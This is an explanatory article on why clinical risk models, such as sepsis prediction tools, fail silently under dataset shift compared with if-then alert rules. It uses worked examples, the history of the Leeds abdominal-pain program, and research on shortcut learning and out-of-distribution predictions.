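# Silent failure of clinical risk models outside their training data, compared with the failure of clinical rules

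## How does a clinical risk model differ from a clinical rule?

Clinical decision support is software that uses a patient's data, usually from the hospital's electronic health record, to give staff information or advice during care. The first systems date from the 1970s. By 2017, more than 90% of American hospitals had record systems with some form of decision support, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Examples include a drug allergy warning and an on-screen estimate of a patient's chance of developing sepsis, the organ failure that can result from the body's reaction to an infection.

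Those two examples use different kinds of program. A rule is an explicit if-then condition, written by people, that triggers an alert whenever a patient meets it. A risk model is a formula or program, fitted to the records of past patients, that outputs the probability of a clinical outcome. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, call the first kind knowledge-based and the second non-knowledge-based. Both have much the same parts (a store of logic, an engine that applies it to the patient's data, and a screen that shows the result), but they differ in where the logic comes from.

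The difference matters most when a tool goes wrong. A risk model can keep producing ordinary-looking percentages long after they have stopped being accurate. Rules can also fail for years before anyone notices, even though anyone can read their logic, so the claim that models are harder to monitor needs evidence.

### A rule and a model in hospital use

Sepsis provides good examples of both, because hospitals have long used computers to try to detect it early. *Diagnostic accuracy of a screening electronic alert tool for severe sepsis* gives a complete rule that ran in an emergency department in the winter of 2012–13. The rule uses the criteria for the systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), which are four crude signs of inflammation throughout the body: a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C, a pulse above 90, more than 20 breaths a minute, and a white blood cell count above 12,000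 or below 4,000. It triggers an alert if a patient meets two of these criteria and has one sign of organ failure, such as low blood pressure, low blood oxygen or a blood lactate above 2 mmol/L. Two signs of organ failure also trigger an alert, even if the patient meets none of the SIRS criteria.

Alerts from such a rule work differently from place to place. In *Assessing the value of a real-time electronic screening algorithm for early detection*, the alert prompts the responsible clinician to confirm an infection and opens a ready-made set of orders. In the Qatari hospital studied in *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar*, the alert goes to the child's nurse, who informs the physician. In both cases, anyone with the criteria and the patient's chart can check by hand whether the alert should have appeared.

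One example of a risk model is the sepsis model that Epic Systems supplies with its health record software. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* describes version 1 as a penalised logistic regression. It computes a weighted sum of demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data, with a penalty that keeps the weights small so that the model does not fit noise. Version 2 is a gradient boosted tree ensemble, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the model uses 66 features, drawn from 900 candidate variables, and produces a new score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. The alert threshold is the predicted risk above which a model's output triggers an alert or action. Epic recommended a threshold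 of 25 for a first evaluation, but each health system sets its own.

A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability, so 25 does not mean a one-in-four chance of sepsis. To find the risk at a score of 25, a hospital has to count how many of its own patients with that score go on to develop sepsis.

Nobody at the bedside could check a score computed from 66 features and many decision trees. Sutton and colleagues judged in 2020 that tools of this kind were not yet in widespread use, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the second Epic model now runs in hundreds of US hospitals.

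### The line in US health IT policy

The US regulation *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024) calls risk models "predictive" decision support interventions and rules "evidence-based" ones. It was issued by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal certification programme for health record software. Predictive interventions use algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data and then produce an output such as a prediction or a classification. Evidence-based interventions rely on rules that people defined in advance, typically by expert consensus.

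A tool's complexity and its danger to the patient don't determine whether it counts as predictive or evidence-based. A sepsis model fitted by plain logistic regression would likely count as predictive. The SOFA score, which measures how badly a patient's organs are failing, would likely count as evidence-based because experts agreed on its scoring rather than fitting it to data. A children's growth chart is a borderline case. Its parameters come from a national sample of children, but ONC doesn't class it as predictive because it describes the spread of a single variable rather than a relationship between variables. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that developers classify their own products; the agency offers examples but does not rule on individual tools.

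*Two Sides of the AI/ML Coin in Health Care*, an ONC blog post for a general audience, distinguishes evidence-based tools, which reflect "how the world should work", from predictive tools, which reflect patterns in how it actually works. The distinction is simplified, but it helps show how each kind of tool can fail. An evidence-based tool can rely on expert advice that has gone out of date, and a predictive tool can rely on a pattern that no longer holds.

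The 2024 regulation also required certified software to let users see how a predictive tool's developers had trained and tested it. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that a rule ONC published on October 28, 2026, ends that duty on December 28, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The new rule still treats evidence-based and predictive tools separately.

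### An invented rule and an invented model

Real sepsis models have too many inputs to follow by hand. A made-up pair, far too simple for a hospital, shows the mechanics.

The rule triggers an alert if a patient's blood lactate is 4 mmol/L or more. Causes of high lactate include a shortage of oxygen in the tissues. Sepsis research often uses a cut-off of 4. For example, *Predictors of early progression to severe sepsis or shock*, a study at a Bronx hospital, classified a patient's sepsis as non-severe only if the first lactate was below 4 and other conditions were met.

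The model estimates the probability p that the patient will develop sepsis in the next day:

logit(p) = −4 + 0.6 × lactate + 1.2 × (blood culture ordered)

The last term is 1 if someone has ordered a blood culture and 0 if not. A blood culture is a test for bacteria in the blood. Doctors order one when they suspect an infection, so this input reflects a clinician's judgement as much as the patient's condition. The model's alert threshold is 15%.

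The model uses the logit because a weighted sum can be any number, while a probability must be between 0 and 1. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p), where p is the probability. For example, a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The logit is 0 at a probability of 50%, negative below that and positive above. A logit L converts back to a probability through the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^−L).

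For a patient with a lactate of 2 and no culture, the sum is −4 + 1.2 = −2.8, which gives a probability of 5.7%. For a patient with a lactate of 4 and a culture, the sum is −4 + 2.4 + 1.2 = −0.4, which gives 40%. The table also includes the other two combinations of lactate and culture.

| Lactate (mmol/L) | Culture ordered | Rule | logit(p) | Predicted risk | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | no alert | −2.8 | 5.7% | no alert |
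| 2 | yes | no alert | −1.6 | 16.8% | alert |
| 4 | no | alert | −1.6 | 16.8% | alert |
| 4 | yes | alert | −0.4 | 40.1% | alert |

In this model, a culture order counts as much as 2 mmol/L of lactate, so the two middle patients get the same risk. With a 15% threshold, the model alerts from a lactate of about 3.8 mmol/L without a culture order and about 1.8 mmol/L with one. It therefore gives the same alerts as an if-then rule with two cut-offs, which a committee could have written. The committee would have had to defend its cut-offs by argument, whereas the model is justified by the factual claim that about 15 in 100 patients who get a 15% prediction develop sepsis.

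That claim comes from fitting the model, which means a statistician picks the three numbers −4, 0.6 and 1.2 so that the outputs agree as closely as possible with what happened to past patients. Each of those patients needs an outcome label, the record of whether the predicted event happened. For sepsis, the label is partly a judgement. In the Qatari hospital, a physician reviews the child's records after an alert and marks on a form whether sepsis is ruled out.

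The training distribution is the pattern of inputs and outcomes in the data used to fit the model. In this example, it includes how high lactate levels were, how readily doctors ordered cultures, and how often each combination of inputs ended in sepsis. The three numbers are fitted to that pattern. Dataset shift is any difference between the training distribution and the data the model is used on, and it comes in several types.

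### Ranking patients and getting the numbers right

A risk model's discrimination and calibration can each be good or bad separately. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20 of them should develop it.

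A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still estimate their risks badly. Imagine 300 patients in three groups of 100, of whom 5, 10 and 20 develop sepsis. A well calibrated model gives the groups risks of 5%, 10% and 20%. A second model gives them 10%, 20% and 40%, which puts the groups in the right order but doubles everyone's risk. Since the AUROC depends only on order, it is 0.66 for both models. It is below 1 because each group contains both patients who develop sepsis and patients who do not. At an alert threshold of 15%, the first model flags 100 patients and the second flags 200. The second model also leads the hospital to expect 70 cases of sepsis, when only 35 patients will develop it.

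Statisticians usually summarise calibration by fitting a straight line that relates the observed outcomes to the predicted logits. Ideally, its intercept is 0 and its slope is 1. An intercept below 0 means that predictions are too high overall, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low. The doubling model has an intercept of about −0.9 when the slope is held at 1.

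Published evaluations tend to report discrimination first. The study of Epic's second model covered 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, with wide variation between institutions and a low share of correct alerts. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* is more useful here because it compared a five-input model with a SIRS-derived rule in one emergency department over 15 months. The model's AUROC was 0.953 and the rule's was 0.606. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because the rule gives only a yes or a no. When the model's output is also reduced to a yes or a no, at its alert threshold of 5%, its AUROC is 0.859. At that threshold, the model caught 76.4% of the patients with severe sepsis or septic shock, while the rule caught 21.6%. However, the model also produced a median of nearly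 ten false alerts a day, compared with fewer than one for the rule.

Only 5.8% of the model's alerts were correct. Every patient it flagged had a predicted risk of at least 5%, and many presumably had a much higher one. If the predictions had been well calibrated, the share of correct alerts should have been clearly higher. The predicted risks were therefore probably too high, which the AUROC of 0.953 does not show.

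### Three kinds of failure

Rules and models are both deterministic once fixed, so the same inputs always give the same output. A fixed model that gives 40.1% for a lactate of 4 with a culture today will give 40.1% next year. ONC's predictive class also covers models that keep adapting to new data, but these are fixed between updates. People sometimes call models probabilistic to contrast them with rules, but the term describes the meaning of the output, not random behaviour by the model. The output describes what happens across many such patients, so one patient who stays well does not refute it.

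"The tool failed" can mean three things. The simplest is that the software breaks. For example, the link to the laboratory goes down, no lactate results arrive, and the program stops or reports an error. Rules and models are equally prone to this.

In other cases the software runs but departs from its specification. The alerts almost disappear if someone enters the lactate rule's threshold as 40, and the patient who should get 40% gets 7% if the model's lactate weight is entered as 0.06. Such errors are easy to make. The Qatar paper gives its rule's threshold for creatinine, a marker of kidney function, as 44.2 mmol/L, almost certainly a misprint for micromoles, a unit a thousand times smaller. A program that used the printed unit would never trigger an alert on creatinine. But both the rule and the model have a specification, so a tester with a calculator can check the software against it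 without waiting to see what happens to any patient.

The hardest case is software that works exactly as designed but whose answer no longer fits the patients. This can happen to a rule. *Linezolid‐Associated Lactic Acidosis Triggering a Sepsis Alert* describes a woman with a bone infection in her foot whose lactate rose because of her antibiotic, linezolid. This set off the hospital's sepsis alert, which was designed to respond to high lactate. After the treatment ended, her lactate was back to 1.8 at a follow-up visit. For the invented model, suppose the hospital starts ordering blood cultures for every feverish patient on arrival. A patient with a lactate of 2 who would have got 5.7% last month now gets 16.8% and an alert, though nothing about the illness has changed. The arithmetic is correct, so comparing the model with its specification will not reveal a fault.

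A silent failure is a loss of correctness that produces no error message and no output that users recognise as wrong. (Hospitals also test new models in "silent mode", with the predictions hidden from staff, but this is unrelated to silent failure.) The term describes what users see, whatever the cause, so it applies to all three kinds of failure. A crashed program that nobody misses has failed silently, and so has a rule with its threshold set at 40. The linezolid alert was visibly wrong, and somebody traced the error to the drug. The problem with the culture orders is harder to notice, because 16.8% is an unremarkable figure for a feverish patient in an emergency department, and staff could easily attribute the extra alerts to a run of sicker patients.

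## What changes in a hospital make a risk model wrong?

A joint distribution, written p(x, y), gives the share of patients who have inputs x together with outcome y. In the invented sepsis model, x is the lactate and the culture order, and y is 1 if the patient develops sepsis and 0 if not. Dataset shift means that p(x, y) in the hospital today differs from p(x, y) in the training data. That definition covers far too much to be useful on its own, because a model can come through some differences unharmed and fail badly under others. It helps to split the joint distribution into parts that can change separately, and there are two ways to do it:

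p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x)

p(x, y) = p(y) × p(x|y)

The bar means "given". In the first line, p(x) is how common each combination of inputs is, and p(y|x) is the risk for patients with those inputs, which a risk model estimates. In the second line, p(y) is how common the outcome is, and p(x|y) is how common each combination of inputs is among patients with the outcome and among those without it. Both lines hold for any set of patients.

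*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) reduces the many types of shift in the machine-learning literature to three basic ones. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the risk for given inputs, p(y|x), stays the same. In prevalence shift, the frequency of the outcome, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome, p(x|y), stays the same. In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same inputs carry a different risk.

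Strictly speaking, prevalence shift also changes p(y|x), since a patient with a high lactate is less likely to have sepsis where sepsis is rare. It has its own name because it multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, which makes it easy to correct.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Discrimination | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | mix of inputs | risk for given inputs | can rise or fall | holds if the model was right for every kind of patient |
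| Prevalence | frequency of the outcome | appearance of patients with and without it | holds | fails by a known factor |
| Concept | risk for given inputs | nothing in particular | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The first two rows are based on proofs in van Amsterdam's *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024). Calibration compares predictions with p(y|x), so a change in p(x) alone cannot make a calibrated model miscalibrated. The AUROC compares the scores of patients who have the outcome with those of patients who do not, so it depends only on p(x|y), and a change in p(y) alone cannot change it.

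### A different mix of patients

In the calibration example, 100 patients each have a true risk of 5%, 10% and 20%. A model that predicts those risks exactly has an AUROC of 0.66. If the hospital's 300 patients become more alike, so that 40 have a risk of 5%, 220 have 10% and 40 have 20%, the AUROC falls to 0.59, because fewer patients have a high or low risk that distinguishes them from the others. The predictions are still correct, and 8 of the 40 patients with a predicted risk of 20% develop sepsis. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

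Van Amsterdam's proof for covariate shift applies only if the model was right for every combination of inputs and the new setting has no kinds of patients who were absent from the training data. Real models don't fully meet either condition. A formula with a few terms is an approximation, and fitting makes it most accurate for the kinds of patients who were most common in the training data.

Suppose the log-odds of sepsis rise with lactate only up to 4 mmol/L and then level off. Few patients at the training hospital had more than 4, so the straight line in the invented model suited nearly everyone. For a patient with a lactate of 8 and no culture, the sum is −4 + 4.8 = 0.8, which gives a risk of 69%, but the true risk is 16.8%, the same as at 4 mmol/L. The model had this error from the start, but it affected too few patients to show up in the averages. If the hospital begins to admit many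 patients with a lactate of 8, the model becomes badly wrong, even though the relation between lactate and sepsis has not changed.

In *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) argue against choosing simple models for safety. They trained models to predict who smoked, using 90,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, and tested them on 9,000 others, sometimes with a different spread of ages. Predictions got worse when the two age distributions differed. Gradient boosting, the method behind Epic's second sepsis model, beat a linear model with or without this shift, because it could fit the true relation between inputs and outcome over more of the range.

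Importance weighting refits the model and counts each training patient in proportion to p(x) in the new population divided by p(x) in the old one. A kind of patient who makes up 2% of the training data and 10% of the new population would get a weight of 5. When tested, this helped the linear model but harmed the flexible one, which had little to gain from it and became noisier. It also can't help with kinds of patients who are missing from the training data, because there are no examples of them to weight.

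### A rarer or commoner outcome

Bayes' rule shows what happens to a prediction when only the prevalence changes. In terms of odds, it reads:

p(y=1|x) / p(y=0|x) = [p(y=1) / p(y=0)] × [p(x|y=1) / p(x|y=0)]

The left side is the patient's odds of the outcome. The first bracket is the odds for an average patient, and the second measures how strongly this patient's inputs point towards the outcome. Prevalence shift does not change the second bracket.

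Suppose the outcome falls from 10% of patients to 5%. The overall odds fall from 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111 to 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526, which multiplies them by 0.474. Every patient's odds change by the same factor. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25. The correct odds are now 0.25 × 0.474 = 0.118, which is a risk of 10.6%, but the unchanged model still predicts 20%.

Multiplying everyone's odds by the same number does not change how patients rank by risk, so the AUROC stays the same. Adding the logarithm of 0.474, which is −0.75, to every logit corrects the predictions. In the invented model, the constant would go from −4 to −4.75 and the other two numbers would not change. Dockès and colleagues point out that a hospital can often estimate the new prevalence well from few examples, because it is a single number.

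Until somebody makes the correction, the alerts get worse, which is easy to miss because their number hardly changes. For example, a model's alert might catch 80% of the patients who will have the outcome and wrongly flag 20% of the rest. Among 1,000 patients, at a prevalence of 10%, it produces 80 correct alerts and 180 false ones, so 31% are correct. At a prevalence of 5%, it produces 40 correct alerts and 190 false ones, so only 17% are correct. The firing rate, the number of alerts in a given period, falls only from 260 to 230. The alerts from an if-then rule with the same rates of hits and false alarms would get worse in the same way, though the rule would not state a probability that could be wrong.

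According to van Amsterdam, whether a hospital should expect covariate or prevalence shift depends on the direction of cause and effect. When a model diagnoses a disease from its symptoms, the disease causes the inputs, and clinics differ mainly in the proportion of patients who are ill. This is prevalence shift, which should degrade calibration but have little effect on the AUROC. When a model predicts a heart attack from age and cholesterol, the inputs help cause the outcome, and clinics differ mainly in the inputs. This is covariate shift, which should degrade the AUROC rather than the calibration.

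Van Amsterdam tested half of this theory on 1,170 published re-evaluations of 342 cardiovascular models. As predicted, the relative change in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. However, only 16 of the re-evaluations were of diagnostic models, and the data included no usable figures on calibration. Many models also use both causes and effects of the outcome as predictors. Age can make sepsis more likely, while a high lactate can result from it, so neither guarantee applies to a sepsis model that uses both.

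If the theory is right, a model whose AUROC and calibration both hold steady at a new hospital has passed a weak test, because the new patients were probably much like the old ones.

### The same inputs, a different risk

Neither proof covers a change in what the inputs mean, which is what happens in the culture-ordering example.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with a lactate of 2 mmol/L. At first, doctors order blood cultures only for the 200 who worry them. The model gives those 200 a risk of 16.8% and the other 800 a risk of 5.7%. If the model is well calibrated, about 34 of the first group and 46 of the second develop sepsis, for a total of 80. Then the hospital makes cultures routine. The input that records whether a culture was ordered is now 1 for everyone, so the model gives all 1,000 patients a risk of 16.8%, above the 15% alert threshold.

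The model now predicts 168 cases of sepsis in this group, but there are still only 80, so patients with a predicted risk of 16.8% have an actual risk of 8%. Alerts in the group rise from 200 to 1,000. Discrimination also gets worse. The AUROC among these patients was 0.62 when the culture order reflected the doctor's suspicion, but it is now 0.5 because they all have the same score.

Cultures have become more common, which changes p(x), and a culture order has become weaker evidence, which changes p(y|x). Subtracting a constant from every logit would correct the total number of expected cases, but it would not restore the information about the doctor's judgement that the input used to contain. The hospital would have to drop the input or replace it with another that records the doctor's suspicion.

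### Technology, population and behaviour

Hospital staff see events, such as the arrival of a new laboratory machine, rather than changes in p(y|x). In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) therefore group the causes of dataset shift by whether they arise in technology, in the population and setting, or in people's behaviour. These groups don't match the mathematical types of shift one to one, and a single event can cause more than one type. The letter's supplement gives the studies behind its examples.

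A risk model can become less accurate when a hospital changes the devices that produce its inputs. For example, damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood. With older tests, a detectable level almost always meant a heart attack. Newer, more sensitive tests can detect troponin in a variety of conditions, so a model trained on results from the old test would overestimate the chance of a heart attack when the new test is positive.

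A change in record software can also make a model wrong, even when the measurements themselves stay the same. One model predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its accuracy dropped suddenly when the hospital replaced its data system, CareVue, with MetaVision, because the two systems recorded the same measurements in slightly different ways. Researchers reworked the inputs so that the model performed well with both systems, which suggests that the relationships it relied on between the measurements and the risk of death still held.

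Changes in diagnosis coding can also make a risk model wrong. When American health care moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, insurance claims for more than 18 million adults showed an immediate rise or fall of over 20% in one in six diagnostic categories. A model that uses such codes as inputs would have received different data for many patients, even though their health had not changed.

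Population and setting changes include moving a model to a hospital with different patients. A model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes had an AUROC of 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied its data and 0.74 at a public hospital for poorer patients. The population can also change where a model is already in use, for example when an urban hospital takes over rural practices. A new disease can change it too, as COVID-19 did for sepsis alerts in 2020.

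Finlayson and colleagues put new treatments in this group too. Statins, which lower cholesterol, reduce the risk of heart disease. As more people took them, a cardiovascular model in England drifted out of calibration, and its evaluators thought statins were the best explanation. A model fitted before a treatment spreads will tend to overstate the risk afterwards, because its training data came from patients who did not receive the treatment.

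Behaviour is probably the hardest of the three to track, since staff can change their habits without anyone installing or announcing anything. Real data offer a close parallel to the invented culture policy. According to a study that Finlayson and colleagues cite, the timing of the order mattered more in a predictive model than the result did for up to 86% of laboratory tests. A test ordered at three in the morning suggests that somebody was worried. If the hospital adds that test to a standard bundle of orders, the model may raise its risk estimate for every patient who gets the bundle.

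Payment rules can change how hospitals label outcomes. After the US Medicare agency introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and the recorded death rate among sepsis patients fell. Hospitals had most likely begun to apply the label to milder cases. A model fitted to the old labels would then seem to miss many patients, and its evaluators would have to decide whether the model or the label was wrong. Staff can also change their behaviour in response to the model's alerts, which makes its accuracy harder to check later.

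### Shortcuts

In most of these examples, the model relied on something with a sensible connection to illness, such as a test result. A model can also rely on accidental patterns in how its data were assembled. Using these patterns instead of the features that indicate the disease is called shortcut learning.

The best-known example is detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained neural networks on X-rays from several sites. Finlayson and colleagues report that the networks failed to carry over to hospitals with different rates of pneumonia, even after training on pooled data. Pooling broadens the training set, but it can also create a shortcut when disease is more common at some sites than at others.

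Suppose a dataset pools 1,000 X-rays from hospital A, where 30% have pneumonia, and 1,000 from hospital B, where 5% do. A program that ignores the lungs and gives every image from hospital A a higher score has an AUROC of 0.72 on the pooled data, but only 0.5, no better than chance, within either hospital. It would also get about 0.72 on a held-out test set from the same pool, so the usual check would not expose the problem.

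A medical image contains many clues to its origin. In 2019, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues found that a network for detecting hip fractures had learned to use the scanner's brand and model and the date of the order, which it inferred from the X-ray alone. The network performed significantly worse when the researchers compared patients who were alike in these respects.

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, looked for shortcuts in 13 datasets covering 207,487 patients, including X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and discharge summaries. They scrambled each record and trained new models on the result. Shuffling all the pixels of an X-ray, for example, destroys anything a doctor could recognise and leaves only overall properties such as the share of dark pixels. The models had an average AUROC of 0.73, but should have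 scored about 0.5, the level of chance, if the datasets had contained no shortcuts.

What the models learned from scrambled data was almost entirely local to its source. When they were tested on scrambled records from other sources, their average AUROC was only 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The share of bright pixels may hold real medical information, since fluid in the lungs makes an X-ray whiter, but it was of little use to these models at other sources.

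Ordinary models, trained on the intact records, had an average AUROC of 0.87 on test data from their own source and 0.68 elsewhere. The model trained on the chest X-ray collection MIMIC-CXR fell from 0.85 to 0.73 on images from Stanford. Ong Ly and colleagues propose to predict such drops by taking the amount by which the model trained on scrambled data beats chance and subtracting it from the ordinary model's score. These estimates averaged 0.04 below the actual external results, but some were much further off. For heart tracings, the method predicted 0.52 and the model achieved 0.70. The Stanford X-ray model barely lost accuracy elsewhere, and its uncorrected score was a better prediction than the corrected one. A high score on scrambled data shows that a shortcut exists, but an ordinary model may use it only in part.

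These models used images, signals and text, whereas a sepsis model mostly uses tables of numbers. But a table can contain something very similar, such as the culture input. This input records a doctor's action, and it predicts sepsis only as long as doctors keep taking that action for the same reasons.

### The Leeds abdominal-pain program

These problems arose before hospitals used neural networks. Around 1970 the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds built a program, later known as AAPHelp, to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. According to *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (Wong, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a doctor recorded the patient's history and signs on a structured paper form, and a 4.7-tonne computer took up to 20 minutes to return a list of possible diagnoses, each with a probability.

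The program was a naive Bayes classifier, which directly uses the second way of splitting the joint distribution. For each disease, it multiplies the disease's frequency by the probability of each of the patient's findings among people with that disease. It then scales the results so they add up to 100%. It is "naive" because it treats the findings as independent of one another once the disease is known.

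De Dombal, Leaper and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain*, tested a computer program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain on 304 patients in Leeds. They found it correct in 91.8% of cases, significantly better than the senior clinicians. In 1976 the group tried it with researchers at Bispebjerg Hospital in Copenhagen, where its accuracy was 65%.

Lea and Jones recounted the failure in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, in a passage quoted at length in the blog post *Algorithms May Not Work on Diverse Populations in All Cultures*. They attribute it to the data rather than the hardware or software. The forms of pancreatitis varied between the two cities, possibly because drinking habits differed, and patients described their pain differently. Both differences change p(x|y), the table of probabilities at the core of the program, so entering Danish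 disease frequencies would not have been enough to fix the program. The Leeds data also left out patients with urinary stones or inflamed fallopian tubes, whom the Copenhagen hospital included. The program presumably could not diagnose diseases it had no data on.

The Leeds group responded by collecting data more widely. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a trial at eight British hospitals in which the program drew on data from 6,000 patients from 13 countries. It was right in 3,911 of 5,739 cases (68.2%). Wong and colleagues report that later international studies, with more than 15,000 patients, found much smaller differences in accuracy between sites. The broader data seem to have made the program more consistent, but its accuracy in the British trial was far below its original 92%.

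Results in Scotland were worse. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989), Graham Sutton tested the program on 6,962 cases at three hospitals. Its accuracy was 48% to 59%, compared with a steady 65% for the clinicians. Wong and colleagues write that the program started out better than all the doctors at one Scottish centre, but its accuracy fell from 78% to 55% over 15 years, while the average for resident doctors held steady.

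Susan Clamp, who worked on the original project and is one of Wong's co-authors, recalls an unpublished finding that doctors tended to stop using the program for obvious cases over time, which may explain part of the fall. That would be covariate shift caused by the users, and it would lower the measured accuracy even if the program remained just as good for any given patient. But the shift would have to be very large to produce the whole decline. If the program were right in 95% of obvious cases and 50% of hard ones, obvious cases would have to drop from about 60% of its work to 10%. Adams and colleagues had already noticed doctors skipping obvious cases in their trial, and adding those cases back raised the program's accuracy only from 68.2% to a little over 70%.

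## Why does a model still return a plausible number, and can its own uncertainty give warning?

The Leeds program's data did not cover urinary stones. It would still have given a Copenhagen patient with one a list of diagnoses whose probabilities added up to 100%, because its calculation could not return "none of these".

Most risk models return a number for any input the software can read, because a fitted model is a procedure for turning inputs into an output. The invented sepsis model gives a risk of 0.1% for an impossible lactate of −5 mmol/L and practically 100% for a lactate of 200. The three numbers in its formula describe how the risk rose with lactate among past patients. The formula contains no record of which lactate values those patients had, so it can't be used to tell whether a new patient resembles any of them. A patient whose data are unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution,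 and a hospital that wants to recognise such patients has to add a separate check.

### How different models extrapolate

The prediction for an out-of-distribution patient depends on the kind of model. Logistic regression extends its fitted line beyond the training data, as in the example of the patient with a lactate of 8, so the predicted risk approaches 100% as lactate rises.

A decision tree sorts patients by a series of cut-offs and gives everyone in the same final group the same value. Gradient boosting adds up many such trees. Suppose the highest lactate cut-off in any of the trees is 6 mmol/L. Patients with lactates of 7, 18 and 180 fall on the same side of every lactate cut-off and, if their other inputs match, get the same prediction, say 45%. Repeating the value of the nearest region is sometimes the better guess, for example if the true risk levels off at high lactates. But a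 wildly wrong input, such as a lactate of 180, can also produce an ordinary-looking prediction.

Neural networks can behave more like logistic regression. Most of them use a component called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such networks give almost any input a probability near 100% for one outcome if all the input's values are multiplied by a large enough number.

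The proof starts from the fact that each layer of the network computes weighted sums and passes them through ReLUs. As long as the same units stay at zero, the network computes a single weighted sum of the inputs. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own weighted sum. With one input, the graph is made of straight pieces, and the last piece continues forever.

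Multiplying all of a patient's inputs by a larger and larger number moves them along a straight line through the regions. Because the regions are convex, the line can't leave one and return to it, and because their number is finite, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the network's score for each outcome changes at a constant rate. Unless two outcomes have identical weights in that region, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit. The network's final step converts scores into probabilities, and the growing gap pushes the top probability towards 100%.

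A sepsis model's top outcome could be "no sepsis", so a patient with extreme values might get a risk near zero. The theorem doesn't specify how far from the training data this happens, and many unfamiliar patients are only slightly unusual. Hein and colleagues point out that neither rescaling the probabilities nor refusing to predict when confidence is low will catch such extreme inputs, since the model's confidence is high.

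Not all models behave like this. A radial basis function network bases its output on the distance between the input and stored training examples. Hein and colleagues show that, far from the data, it assigns nearly equal probabilities to all outcomes, or about 50% each when there are two. That is less extreme than 100%, but it would still trigger an alert in a sepsis model with a 15% threshold.

### Two faults in the data feed

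A fault in the software that delivers an input can also make that input unfamiliar. Most models need a number for every input, so the software fills in missing values, often with the average or median from the training data. This method, called imputation, works reasonably well for occasional gaps but can fail badly when a whole data feed stops.

Suppose the invented model's lactate feed fails and the software fills in 1.0 mmol/L for everyone. A patient with a lactate of 4 and a culture order should have a predicted risk of 40%. The logit is now −4 + 0.6 + 1.2 = −2.2, which gives 10%. This is below the alert threshold of 15%, so no alert is sent for the patient.

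In a different fault, the laboratory starts sending lactate in milligrams per decilitre. One mmol/L is about 9 mg/dL, so a lactate of 2 mmol/L arrives as 18. For a patient without a culture order, the logit is −4 + 10.8 = 6.8, and the risk rises from 5.7% to 99.9%. The table shows these two cases, a milder effect of the same unit fault, and a misplaced decimal point.

| Patient | Lactate received | Correct risk | Risk shown | Model | Rule (alert at 4 or more) |
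|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate 4, culture | 1.0 (filled in) | 40.1% | 10.0% | loses a correct alert | loses a correct alert |
| Lactate 2, no culture | 18 (wrong unit) | 5.7% | 99.9% | false alert | false alert |
| Lactate 0.6, no culture | 5.4 (wrong unit) | 2.6% | 31.9% | false alert | false alert |
| Lactate 4, culture | 0.4 (decimal slip) | 40.1% | 7.2% | loses an alert | loses an alert |

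The rule fails in the same cases as the model. Even if the software leaves the missing lactate blank instead of filling it in, the rule usually still gives no alert, because most programs treat "blank is at least 4" as not true. A programmer could make the rule report missing results, but could do the same for the model's software.

Someone may well notice a 99.9% risk of sepsis in a patient who is sitting up and eating breakfast, especially if the next patient also has 99.9%. The 31.9% is less conspicuous. Faults that lower the predicted risk are even harder to notice, because 10% and 7.2% are ordinary figures and nobody expects an alert for them.

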